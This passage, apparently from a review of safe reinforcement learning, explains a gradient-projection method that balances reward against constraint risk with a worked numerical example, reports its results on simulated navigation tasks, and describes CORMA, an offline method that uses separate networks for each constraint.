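u⁺ = u − (u · v/‖v‖²)v and v⁺ = v − (u · v/‖u‖²)u.

Positive combinations of u⁺ and v⁺ form a cone, and any small enough step in the cone raises the reward and lowers the risk. The program gives more weight to the direction whose original gradient was shorter. With u = (1, 0) and v = (−1.6, 1.2), u⁺ is (0.36, 0.48) and v⁺ is (0, 1.2). Their weights are ⅔ and ⅓, so the update is (0.24, 0.72). This update raises the reward and lowers the risk, whereas u + v = (−0.6, 1.2) would lower the reward.

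Hao and colleagues prove that this works as long as the conflicting gradients are not exactly opposite, the gradients are exact, and the steps are small enough. In practice, the program estimates the gradients from samples. If they point in almost exactly opposite directions, it follows only the one that lowers the risk.

On four simulated navigation tasks, the method's violation rates ranged from 0.3% to 4.9%. It had the lowest rate on three tasks and was close to the lowest on the fourth. On the race-car task, its lower violation rate came with a lower reward, 13.9 compared with 17.7 for a method that had a violation rate of 26%.

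The method does not resolve conflict among the constraints, a problem that Hao and colleagues describe as the subject of GradS. The merged risk can fall while one constraint gets worse, so the proof covers the merged risk but not each constraint. For example, if one violation shrinks from 2 to 1 and another grows from 0.5 to 0.9, the smooth maximum still falls because it depends mostly on the largest violation.

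### Separate networks for separate constraints

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) trains policies entirely from recorded data, on tasks with the same two or three types of constraint as those of Yao and colleagues. To avoid conflicts over shared parameters, it divides the work among several networks. The policy receives the remaining budget for each cost and a target for the remaining reward. If the target is too high, the policy may break the limits to reach it. One small network per constraint predicts a suitable target, and another network sets how much weight each prediction gets.

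In another version, a single network predicts the target from all the budgets. This version broke at least one limit on each of the ten tasks, with normalised costs from 1.19 to 1.87. With separate networks, the costs ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, and the reward was higher on nine tasks and equal on the tenth.

This result contrasts with the experiment on walking robots, where a shared critic for ten costs did about as well as separate ones. But the joint network here had to produce a single reward target that suited every constraint, while the shared critic had a separate output for each cost. Each of the separate networks also learned from recorded runs selected for low cost on its own constraint, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.
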